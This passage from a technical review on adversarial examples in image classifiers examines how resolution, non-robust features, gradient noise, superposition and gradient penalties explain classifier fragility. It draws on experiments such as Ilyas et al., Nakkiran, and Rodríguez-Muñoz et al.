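ε × k/n

and with an L2 limit it was

ε × √(k/n)

When Godfrey and colleagues plotted the attack's success rate against this number, the curves for different k were almost identical. For example, changing a random 10% of the values by 8 grey levels should work about as well as changing all of them by 0.8. The success rate fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

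A linear classifier follows the same rule. With a max-norm limit, the attacker gains ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the available pixels, and a random selection of k pixels has on average k/n of the total. With an L2 limit, the attacker gains ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so the gain scales roughly with the square root of k/n. Fawzi and colleagues had found this rule for the shortest L2 perturbation, and it now extends to success rates and the max norm. It works less well for an L1 limit, under which an attacker on a linear classifier would put the whole change into the most influential pixel available.

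The experiments support the claim that many small effects add up in real networks. If a few pixels accounted for most of the sensitivity, a random 10% of pixels would usually not include them, and the curves would not match so closely. But the experiments do not show whether the weights are noise or carry information, since both kinds add up in the same way.

They also do not show what happens when an image gains pixels. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that limiting an attacker to k directions is effectively the same as attacking data with k dimensions, but that would be true only if weights kept their size as images grew. When an attacker can change more pixels in the same network's input, the weights stay the same, so the effect of a max-norm perturbation grows in proportion to k, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' original calculation. A network built for larger images starts with smaller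 weights, so the effect grows only as √n.

More directions also let a single perturbation change the labels a classifier gives to many images at once. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes such perturbations, which change each image's label to one chosen by the attacker. The number of images that one perturbation could affect in this way increased with resolution. It was also higher for networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can only memorise their training images, and lower for ensembles of networks. The last two results would be expected if part of the attacker's freedom came from noise that differs between networks.

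### 192 networks at four resolutions

The largest test of resolution is the 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. They reduced large photographs to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels a side, which removed detail but kept the same content. At each size they trained four kinds of network: MobileNet, ResNet50, EfficientNet, and a small classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder. They trained separate versions of each with no defence, with adversarial training, and with each of two defences that clean up the image first, JPEG compression and denoising. They repeated this on three image collections, for a total of 192 networks.

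They attacked each correctly classified test image with small gradient steps until the network's answer changed, and recorded the mean squared change per pixel value. For each network, they calculated the threshold that was enough to change the answer for 90% of these images. On the food and AI-generated images, this threshold was lower at 400 pixels than at 64 for every combination of network and defence.

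The √n law predicts the size of the fall. The L2 norm of the gradient does not depend on n, so neither does the L2 norm of the perturbation needed. The mean squared change is the square of the perturbation's norm divided by n, so it should fall by a factor of (400/64)², or about 39. The factor would be 1 if image size did not affect the change needed per pixel. The table gives the measured factors.

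| Network | Food, no defence | Food, adversarial training | AI-generated images, no defence | AI-generated images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28 | 14 | 92 | 342 |
| ResNet50 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 132 | 235 |
| EfficientNet | 14 | 13 | 8.4 | 23 |
| CLIP with small classifier | 6.5 | 4.9 | 26 | 26 |

For the food images, every factor is between 1 and 39, so the networks became more fragile, but more slowly than the law implies. Several factors for the AI-generated images are far above 39. The networks had to identify which of ten image generators made each of these pictures, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters more when a classifier relies on weak cues. Faint traces of a generator may be visible only at high resolution. If so, larger images let the networks use features that are informative but easy to disturb, and some of the extra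 fragility comes from those features rather than from noise.

Adversarial training removed the dependence on image size for images with copied pixels, but not for the photographs. The real detail in the photographs may be the reason. Another possible reason is that the attack used in training stopped as soon as it changed the network's answer, so the networks trained on perturbations that had only just succeeded.

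Forcing a chosen wrong label also became easier at higher resolution. On the food images, the most robust networks required 3.6 times as much squared change for a chosen wrong label as for any wrong label at 64 pixels, and 2.6 times as much at 400. The ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3 on the vegetable-seed images but showed no steady trend on the AI-generated images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that the extra change needed becomes negligible as n grows, but the proof assumes that image classes are spread out, which their measurements of localization contradict. The √n law does not explain the falling ratio either, because it affects both kinds of attack equally.

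The CLIP results show that the number of network inputs cannot be the only cause. On the vegetable-seed images, the squared change needed to fool the undefended CLIP classifier fell tenfold as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels, from 0.00000174 to 0.000000173. In grey levels, the typical change per value fell from 0.34 to 0.11. But this classifier first resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so its encoder always receives 150,528 values. The encoder also has the same weights at every resolution, so a law about how weights shrink with n cannot explain the fall.

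Image size affects how much control the attacker has over CLIP's inputs. A 64-by-64 image has 12,288 values, and any perturbation of it looks coarse once CLIP has enlarged the image. If the available patterns were a random selection of directions, Fawzi and colleagues' rule would make the required squared change about 12 times as large as for an attacker with full control. The measured requirement fell 4.8-fold between 64 and 256 pixels, so coarse patterns seem to work better than random ones. It then halved between 256 and 400 pixels, although CLIP shrinks both sizes to 224. The way the change is measured may partly explain this. If resizing gives some pixels little weight, the attacker can leave them unchanged, and they lower the average change without making the attack any harder.

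The starting weights are also unlikely to explain the growing fragility of the other three kinds of network. MobileNet, ResNet50 and EfficientNet end by averaging each feature map over all its positions. A larger image produces more positions, so each counts for less in the average. With a fixed amount of striding, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula for average-pooling gives gradient entries that shrink in proportion to 1/n, fast enough to cancel the growth in the number of pixels. (Their own networks for the enlarged CIFAR-10 images ended with max-pooling, which has no such effect.) The formula does not strictly cover residual connections, but it suggests that these three kinds of network would start out about equally fragile at every resolution. Their growing fragility would then have to come from training, which increased the gradients about tenfold in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues'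 average-pooling experiment.

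## Is the perturbation noise, or does it carry information about the class?

Copied pixels make some gradient noise easy to identify, but ordinary photographs contain no such copies. To test a perturbation of an ordinary photograph, researchers can try it on another network, or train a new network on perturbed images and see whether it learns anything about natural ones. The results should differ depending on the source of the network's sensitivity.

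| Source of the sensitivity | Does the perturbation fool another network? | Does it teach a new network about natural images? |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover random starting weights | No | No |
| Overfitting to particular training images | Mainly networks trained on the same images | No |
| Patterns that pooling and striding leave in the gradient | Mainly networks of similar design | No |
| Patterns that predict the class of new images | Yes, if the other network uses them too | Yes |

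A perturbation that transfers cannot consist only of noise private to one network. Ruling out noise that several networks share takes the second test.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks are fragile because they rely on patterns that predict the class but can be reversed by a small perturbation. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker applies the most damaging permitted perturbation to every image. A useful feature that fails this condition is predictive but fragile, like the faint brightness difference in Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard's images of lines.

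Ordinary training does not discourage the use of such features. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes with normally distributed features, for which the best classifier is linear. If the features vary independently, this classifier weights each one by its class average divided by its variance. Suppose feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40. This classifier has no gradient noise and is 98.7% accurate, but changing each feature by about 0.12 is enough to change its prediction for a typical example. A classifier that used only feature A would also have no gradient noise and would withstand a change of almost 1, but its accuracy would be 84%.

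### Training on mislabelled pictures

To find out whether real perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training image, they picked a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network predict that class. They limited the perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5, or about 2.3 grey levels for a typical pixel value. They then relabelled the image with the target class, so a cat might be labelled "deer". Finally, they trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

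They made one training set with random target classes and another where the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet photographs in nine groups of animals.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
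| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is the clearer test because dog breeds make up about 58% of the original ImageNet classes in the other dataset.

The version that always uses the next class is the strongest evidence that the perturbations are not pure noise. A network that learned the visible objects from it would call cats "deer" and get almost every test image wrong. If the network had instead learned to recognise meaningless perturbations, it would do no better than guessing, because natural images lack those patterns. The new network reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also occur in natural images of the right class. Accuracy was similar, at 44%, on a separately collected set of CIFAR-like photographs.

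A control experiment supports this interpretation. When the researchers made the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, the new network classified 5.8% of test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class. It had learned to associate the visible objects with their wrong labels. Perturbations of this size apparently could not change the features that the adversarially trained network used.

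Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training image, they took another image at random and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both images in much the same way. They gave the altered image the training image's label. Any feature that the adversarially trained network did not use then had no systematic connection with the labels. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on unaltered test images and 21.9% robust accuracy at an L2 limit of 0.5. Robust accuracy was 0% after ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% after adversarial training. Changing the training data therefore made the network noticeably less fragile, even with the usual random starting weights, training method and 3,072 inputs, although most of the fragility remained.

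### Objections to the experiment

The random-target result is weaker evidence than it looks. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain how this can happen. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the labels, but the attack shifts it by 0.1 towards each image's new label. This creates a slight correlation that a network can learn from. When the target is always the next class, the feature's much larger original value still points to the wrong label, so this leakage cannot explain the 43.7%.

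Goh raised a second problem in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). By the definition above, a feature can count as predictive but fragile when it is the sum of a robust, useful part and a fragile, useless one. The useless part would be gradient noise. Engstrom and colleagues reply that an attack on such a feature would change only the useless part, so a new network trained on the attacked images would associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on natural images. The network in the experiment did not fail in this way.

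Eric Wallace suggested a third explanation, that the new network merely copies the old one through the labels. This is true in a sense, but it does not show that the perturbations are noise. The experiment also worked when the new network had a different architecture, so the perturbations could not have passed on particular weights. They passed on a set of patterns, and a network that copied only useless patterns would classify natural images badly.

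### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other perturbations fail both tests. Nakkiran pictures the input gradient as the sum of a component that points along the data manifold and contains features of the target class, and a random component that points off it. PGD follows both. To suppress the features, Nakkiran trained ten more networks with the same design as the attacked one but different starting weights, and changed the attack to minimise

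loss of the attacked network on the target class + average loss of the ten others on the true class

The perturbation then has to fool one network while the other ten still give the right answer. The table shows how often perturbations made a network choose the target class, and what a new network learned from images relabelled with the next class. "Next class" is the share of test images that the new network assigned to the next class, which is the wrong answer it would give if it had learned from the visible objects.

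| Perturbation | Attacked network fooled | Fresh network fooled | New network: correct class | New network: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, max norm 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, max norm 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 norm 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 norm 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled its target network almost every time, but hardly ever fooled a new network that was not used to make the perturbations. This is the best evidence that an ordinary network has a large sensitivity that other networks don't share, of the kind that remnants of its starting weights would produce. It also suggests that the network would still be vulnerable to perturbations within the usual size limits even if every predictive but fragile feature were removed.

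The new network's failure to learn from these perturbations is harder to interpret. The second term of the loss favors perturbations that push the other ten networks toward the image's true class. A perturbation to a cat image might therefore strengthen fragile features of a cat while exploiting weaknesses specific to the attacked network. A new network trained to label that image "deer" would learn the wrong association from those features too, which would lower its accuracy even if the perturbation also contained some features of deer.

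Nakkiran built a second example in which the data contain no fragile features. Each image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), apart from a little random variation in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one epoch, before it had memorised the wrong labels. Overfitting can therefore make a network extremely fragile, much as in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with noise images.

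Engstrom and colleagues reply that they accept adversarial examples can come from such "bugs" and never meant to deny it. They claim that fixing bugs will not be enough, because standard attacks also reverse features that help classify new images. They see Nakkiran's result as support for a link between transfer and learning, since models also learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer. In the 2019 paper, they had trained five architectures on images relabelled with the next class. Architectures that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with perturbations made against the original ResNet-50. Nakkiran's perturbations fall on the same trend line.

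They also argue that networks rely more on the fragile features than on the visible objects, because their network gave the correct class for 43.7% of test images and the next class for only 16.2%. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD under the max norm, the network gave the correct class for 23.7% and the next class for 40.4%. How much a network learns from perturbations depends on the attack, so these percentages do not measure how much of the input gradient is informative.

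### Separating the shared part from the private part

Both sets of results make sense if the gradient has a part that networks share and a part private to each. Let s be the shared part, and let a be the private part of network A's gradient, at right angles to s. If an attacker takes a step of length ε along the whole gradient s + a, the loss of another network B rises by about

ε × ‖s‖² / ‖s + a‖

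If the private part makes up three quarters of the squared length of A's gradient, a step of length ε along the full gradient causes a rise of ε‖s‖/2 on B. This is half the rise that a step of the same length along the shared part s would cause, because much of the step goes in directions to which B does not respond. On A, a step along the full gradient is twice as effective as one along s.

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) isolated some of the shared part using a single network. They made many copies of an image, added random noise to each, and averaged the gradients computed on these copies. The table compares attacks on ImageNet networks with ordinary and averaged gradients, using the same number of gradient computations for both. Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to 15 grey levels, nearly twice the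 usual limit.

| Made against | Tested on | Fooled, ordinary gradient | Fooled, averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet152 | DenseNet121 | 52.5% | 81.3% |
| VGG13 | ResNet152 | 14.3% | 33.5% |
| VGG13 | VGG19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

Wu and colleagues then split the gradient of a ResNet34 at one image into the averaged direction and the remainder. A small step in either direction changed the ResNet34's prediction. A small step in the averaged direction also changed the prediction of a DenseNet121, but even a large step along the remainder did not. This is what one would expect if the averaged direction is shared between the networks and the remainder is specific to the ResNet34, though the test covered only one image. Across 5,000 images, averaging over more noisy copies brought the gradient steadily closer to the other network's. *Enhancing the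 Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) also finds that correcting the gradient with its average over nearby inputs improves transfer, with about the same success against the network used to compute the attack.

Averaging the gradient over nearby inputs removes only the part that varies between them, which may not include all of the private part. In a linear classifier, for example, the gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging would leave the random weights of the border pixels unchanged. The experiments therefore show that the rapidly varying part of the gradient is mostly private, but not that everything left after averaging is informative. A network could have much more private noise than this method detects.

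The VGG results suggest that some of the shared part comes from network design. Perturbations made against VGG13 fooled VGG19 six times as often as they fooled ResNet152, although all three networks were trained on ImageNet. Transfer also depended on direction. With FGSM, examples made against DenseNet121 fooled VGG13 47.6% of the time, but examples made against VGG13 fooled DenseNet121 only 19.1% of the time. Wu and colleagues point out that similarity between the two networks cannot explain this difference alone, because similarity is the same in both directions. A larger network-specific part in VGG13's gradient could explain it, since examples made against VGG13 would then transfer less well, while VGG13 would remain vulnerable to examples made against other networks.

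### Reading the class from the perturbation

People can often recognize a photograph's class from its perturbations alone once averaging has removed enough of the part specific to each network. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) attacked 200 ImageNet photographs through 270 networks, using ten noisy copies of each photograph per network. They averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph, reversed the sign of the average, and showed the result without the photograph. People picked the correct class from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 5%. VGG16, which was not used to make the perturbations, reached 56% on these averages and 5.5% on perturbations made against a single network.

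The averaged perturbations also reduced accuracy more. Menn and colleagues kept only the sign of each pixel change and set its size to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, four test networks correctly classified 81.8% of the original photographs, 63.3% after the single-network perturbations, and 13.2% after the averaged ones. The single-network perturbations had the smaller effect even though one of the four test networks was the one they targeted.

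People mostly recognised a faint negative of the object already in the picture, which Menn and colleagues call masking. Masking lowers the score of the correct class by weakening the features that support it. Attacks aimed at a chosen class also added features of that class, but these varied between networks, so they were harder to see in the average. The researchers conclude that content people can recognise is the key to fooling networks. Their evidence supports this for the part of the perturbation that the networks share. But averaging over 270 networks shrinks independent noise about 16-fold, so the shared part could dominate the average even if it were a small part of each perturbation.

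A classifier can sometimes predict a label from a perturbation that contains no features of natural images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, collected one-step perturbations and gave each the label of the image it came from. A linear classifier could sort them by label perfectly, even when the attacked network had random weights and so contained no information about the classes.

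The reason is simple for a two-layer ReLU network. Let W hold the weights of its hidden units and a the weights that combine their outputs. The input gradient of the network's output adds up the weights of the active units only. About half of the units are active for any image, so every gradient has a substantial component in one fixed direction, Wᵀa. In a simplified calculation, the dot product of the gradient with this direction averages ½ and typically varies by only about 0.02 for a wide network with CIFAR-10 inputs. To raise the loss, an attacker moves along the gradient for images of one class and against it for images of the other. The sign of the perturbation's dot product with Wᵀa therefore reveals the label, but only because the attacker used the label to choose the perturbation's direction.

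This does not undermine the relabelling experiment, because its test images contained no perturbations. Perturbations from a random network would have helped the new network fit its training labels but not classify natural photographs. The same finding does suggest why a new network might learn the perturbations before the visible objects. Zhang and colleagues found that even perturbations from fully trained networks were easier to classify than the original images, although a linear classifier no longer sorted them perfectly when the networks had been trained with a large learning rate.

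### Features that overlap inside the network

A more recent account starts with how a network stores concepts. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, and a concept such as "has wheels" may correspond to a direction in the space of those lists. A layer of 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold more if the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one concept then slightly activates others. This interference does little harm on natural images, where few concepts occur at once.

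An attacker can activate many concepts at once. Suppose 100 concepts share 20 dimensions and each overlaps with the others by about 0.2. If the attacker changes 99 of them by only 0.02 each, in the right directions, the remaining one changes by

99 × 0.02 × 0.2 ≈ 0.4

This is Goodfellow and colleagues' sum of many tiny effects, with concepts in place of pixels.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 input values into 20 and then reconstruct them. When most inputs are zero most of the time, such a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The more features it stored, the more vulnerable it was to adversarial perturbations, except for a dip when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored.

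Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's values from a few active features at a time. These worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 than on an ordinary one, as expected if adversarial training reduces superposition. But a network that responds to fewer patterns may be easier to reconstruct whether or not those patterns overlap. In the last stage of the network, the PGD attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351. This is consistent with an attack that acts through many concepts at once, but it does not show that interference between them caused the error.

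Stevinson and colleagues show most clearly that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class and the class with the most evidence is correct, so they could recompute the true answer after every attack. They forced the network into superposition by passing the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. PGD perturbations closely matched the ones they had predicted from the resulting overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

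The same experiments may explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence for certain classes tended to occur together, the networks arranged those classes in similar ways that reduced interference. With correlations between pairs of classes, 33% of attacks transferred, and with correlations linking all the classes, 98% did. The starting weights were random in every case, so structure in the data was enough to give the networks a shared weakness.

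For real images the evidence is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and used the class overlaps to predict how a perturbation would affect the scores of classes that were neither its source nor its target. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Some correlation would occur whatever makes the network fragile, because the scores are weighted sums of the last layer's values, and a perturbation that raises one score will tend to raise others with similar weights. Most CIFAR-10 classifiers have far more than ten dimensions in that layer, so overlap between classes probably explains little of their fragility, although concepts in earlier layers may overlap too. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for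 vulnerability but not necessary.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account with predictive but fragile features. Elimadi used the same kind of small reconstruction network, but made 30 of the 100 inputs strong and 70 weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak inputs at every setting tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two settings where inputs were most often zero. The result suggests that robust networks have less superposition because they drop fragile features. However, the design almost guarantees this result, because a weak input could never exceed 0.2 and the attacker's budget in these settings was around 1, enough to overwrite any weak input entirely.

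### Whether interference is noise

If wheels slightly raise a network's score for "cat", that sensitivity carries no information about cats, because natural pictures with wheels are no more likely to show one. By the usual definition it is gradient noise. Unlike noise left over from the starting weights, however, it consists of patterns that the network uses to recognize other classes, and correlations in the data can give it the same form in many networks. Averaging over those networks would not remove it, and a perturbation that exploits it can transfer between them.

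Stevinson and colleagues' formula explains why such a perturbation looks meaningless. Suppose a network stores seven classes as evenly spaced directions in two dimensions, and an attacker wants it to mistake an image of one class for a neighbouring class. The best perturbation under an L2 limit changes the evidence for each class in proportion to how well that class's direction lines up with the difference between the target and source directions. Only about 11% of the perturbation's squared length comes from weakening evidence for the source class and adding evidence for the target, and the other 89% comes from changing the evidence for the other five classes.

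That small genuine part matters for the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis say that superposition can explain the experiment, because perturbations are made of interfering combinations of useful features, but interference alone would not be enough. A network that learned to call wheel-like patterns "cat" would also call trucks cats, which would lower its accuracy on natural images. To classify natural images correctly, it must also have found real features of the target class in the perturbations. Interference is therefore best treated as a third category, a sensitivity that networks can share because of the data but that does not help them predict the class in question.

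## Does cleaning or shrinking the gradient make a classifier robust?

Studying perturbations can show what a network is sensitive to, but not how robust it would be without part of that sensitivity. To test this, researchers change the input gradient during training and then attack the resulting network. Some methods shrink the gradient, and others make it look more like the object in the picture. These effects are hard to separate because removing noise from a gradient also shrinks it.

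### Why adversarial training shrinks the gradient

Suppose a network trains on an equal mix of original images and copies perturbed with FGSM. Its loss on one image is then

½ × [L(x) + L(x + δ)]

For a small ε, the perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient, ‖g‖₁. Substituting this gives

½ × [L(x) + L(x) + ε‖g‖₁] = L(x) + (ε/2) × ‖g‖₁

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the gradient. This is the equivalence that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved. Training only on the perturbed copies doubles the penalty. In the earlier example with 3,072 gradient entries of absolute size 0.03 and an ε of 8/255, the equal mix adds about 1.4 to the loss.

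δ depends on the network's weights, but a training step holds it fixed. To first order this makes no difference, because a tiny change in the weights hardly ever flips the sign of a gradient entry. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried a version that accounts for this dependence and found no significant difference.

If the attacker's changes to the image are limited in L2 norm, the same derivation gives a penalty on the L2 norm of the input gradient. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed such a penalty in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new images, and called it double backpropagation. One backward pass computes the input gradient, and a second computes how its size depends on the weights.

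### Vulnerability follows the size of the gradient

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks of the same design. They trained some with a penalty on the L1 or L2 norm of the gradient, some on one-step adversarial examples, and some on seven-step PGD examples, each at many strengths. They attacked every network with PGD, allowing changes of up to 0.5% of the brightness range, or 1.3 grey levels.

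A network's average gradient norm almost completely determined how often the attack succeeded, regardless of the training method. The curves for gradient penalties nearly coincided with those for the corresponding adversarial training. All these methods also lost about the same amount of accuracy for a given gain in robustness. One other penalty did worse at high strengths. It acts on the gradient differences between every pair of classes, including classes the network already considers very unlikely.

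This is strong evidence that gradient size matters for small perturbations, because the researchers changed it directly and vulnerability changed with it. When they repeated the measurements with FGSM, DeepFool and attacks under an L2 limit, the success rates differed, but their relation to gradient size stayed much the same.

The ratio of the gradient's L1 norm to its L2 norm also stayed fixed across the training methods. This ratio is √k for a gradient with k entries of equal size and zeros elsewhere, so it would be lower if the gradient were concentrated on fewer pixels. These networks apparently became more robust without concentrating their sensitivity in this way. Their gradients could still have become less noisy if the noise was spread over the same pixels as the useful part of the gradient.

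The equivalence between penalising the gradient and adversarial training holds less well for large perturbations. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the squared L2 norm of the gradient in networks for handwritten digits, house numbers and letters. These networks resisted FGSM examples made against other networks, often better than adversarially trained networks when ε was above 0.3, but still seemed vulnerable to examples made against themselves. On the house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training worked better than either alone, which would be surprising if the two were equivalent at that size.

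### Gradient penalties on photographs

For years, gradient penalties did much worse than adversarial training on large photographs. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, nearly closed the gap. They took a Swin-B vision transformer already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, without adversarial examples, using a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient. The table compares its accuracy under AutoAttack with that of the same architecture after ordinary training and after adversarial training with three-step PGD.

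| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy and took about 63% of the computing time per batch. A separate test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gave similar results for the paper's Swin-B network, with 79.1% accuracy on 1,000 unaltered ImageNet images and 53.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

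The gradient penalty trails adversarial training by 0.4 percentage points for perturbations of size 1/255 and by 4.5 for perturbations of size 4/255. This widening gap is expected, because the penalty controls the gradient only at the image itself, while the effect of a larger perturbation also depends on the gradient farther away. In one of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, the gradient at the original images was on average about half as large as around them.

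The activation function explains much of the earlier failure. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50 with GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape, and gradient penalties then worked almost as well as adversarial training. With ReLU, the penalties sharply reduced accuracy on unaltered images and barely raised robust accuracy. This is plausibly because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and a penalty on the gradient at a single point doesn't account for jumps nearby. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used ReLU networks, but tested them on much smaller perturbations.

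These results show that reducing the gradient is enough to produce most of the robustness that adversarial training gives, but not that the part removed was noise. Both methods lowered the transformer's accuracy on unaltered images by six to seven percentage points. Removing pure noise should not reduce accuracy, so the penalty probably also suppressed predictive but fragile features.

### A small gradient is not the same as a clean one

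A linear classifier illustrates the difference between the size of a gradient and the noise in it. Suppose its useful weights have an L2 norm of 1 and give an image a score of 2. It also has noise weights at right angles to these, with a norm of 3, which add nothing to the image's score. The image's distance to the decision boundary is its score divided by the norm of all the weights. The table shows what happens when we shrink the weights, clean them, or do both in different ways.

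| Change to the classifier | Score | Gradient norm | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3.16 | 0.63 |
| Divide all weights by 3.16 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Remove the noise weights | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Remove the noise weights, then multiply the rest by 3.16 | 6.3 | 3.16 | 2 |

The distance to the decision boundary depends on the size of the gradient relative to the score. Shrinking every weight equally does not help, because the score shrinks as well. Removing the noise triples the distance, even if the remaining weights are then scaled up until the gradient is as large as before.

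During training, the classification loss usually keeps the gradient from shrinking uselessly through division of all the weights by a constant, since that would lower the scores of correct classes and raise the loss. Removing the noise weights doesn't raise the loss, so a penalty on gradient size should remove noise first. After that, the penalty can shrink the gradient further only by reducing sensitivities that help the network classify.

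*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) makes this argument for the data manifold. The gradient's squared length is the sum of a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and only removing the part along the manifold raises the classification loss on natural images. The paper also proves that, for very small random noise, the share of a network's response caused by noise perpendicular to the manifold equals the perpendicular part's share of the gradient's squared length. This follows because equal noise in every direction changes the output by a mean square proportional to the gradient's squared length, and the same rule holds for each part.

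They then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training, each at increasing strength. They used an autoencoder to estimate the directions along the manifold. With little or no regularization, the networks responded more to random changes off the manifold than to changes of the same size along it. Moderate regularization reduced the response off the manifold and left the response along it roughly constant. Strong regularization reduced both, and accuracy fell steeply as the response along the manifold fell.

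The gradient-noise explanation predicts this sequence. The main limitation is that the researchers measured responses to random noise, not robust accuracy under attack. Their autoencoder also only approximates the manifold, so some of what lies off it may still be informative.

### Gradients that look like the object

Repeatedly changing an image to raise an ordinary network's score for some class usually produces a grainy version of the original. Doing the same with an adversarially trained network produces an image that looks much like a member of the class. Researchers say such a network has perceptually aligned gradients.

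Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect under randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions on many noisy copies of an image, so the effect is not limited to training on adversarial examples. It also follows from the argument about penalties, because a gradient with its noise removed consists mostly of patterns that occur in real images.

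But more robustness does not always make the gradient more image-like. Srinivas and colleagues compared classifiers' gradients with those of a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, which indicate how to make an image more typical of its class. The resemblance increased up to a moderate level of regularization and then declined. The most strongly regularized networks responded little to changes in any direction, but their accuracy was poor.

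### Training directly for aligned gradients

Those experiments made networks robust and then examined their gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse by training for aligned gradients without using adversarial examples. They added a loss term equal to 1 minus the cosine of the angle between each class score's gradient and a chosen target direction. This term doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

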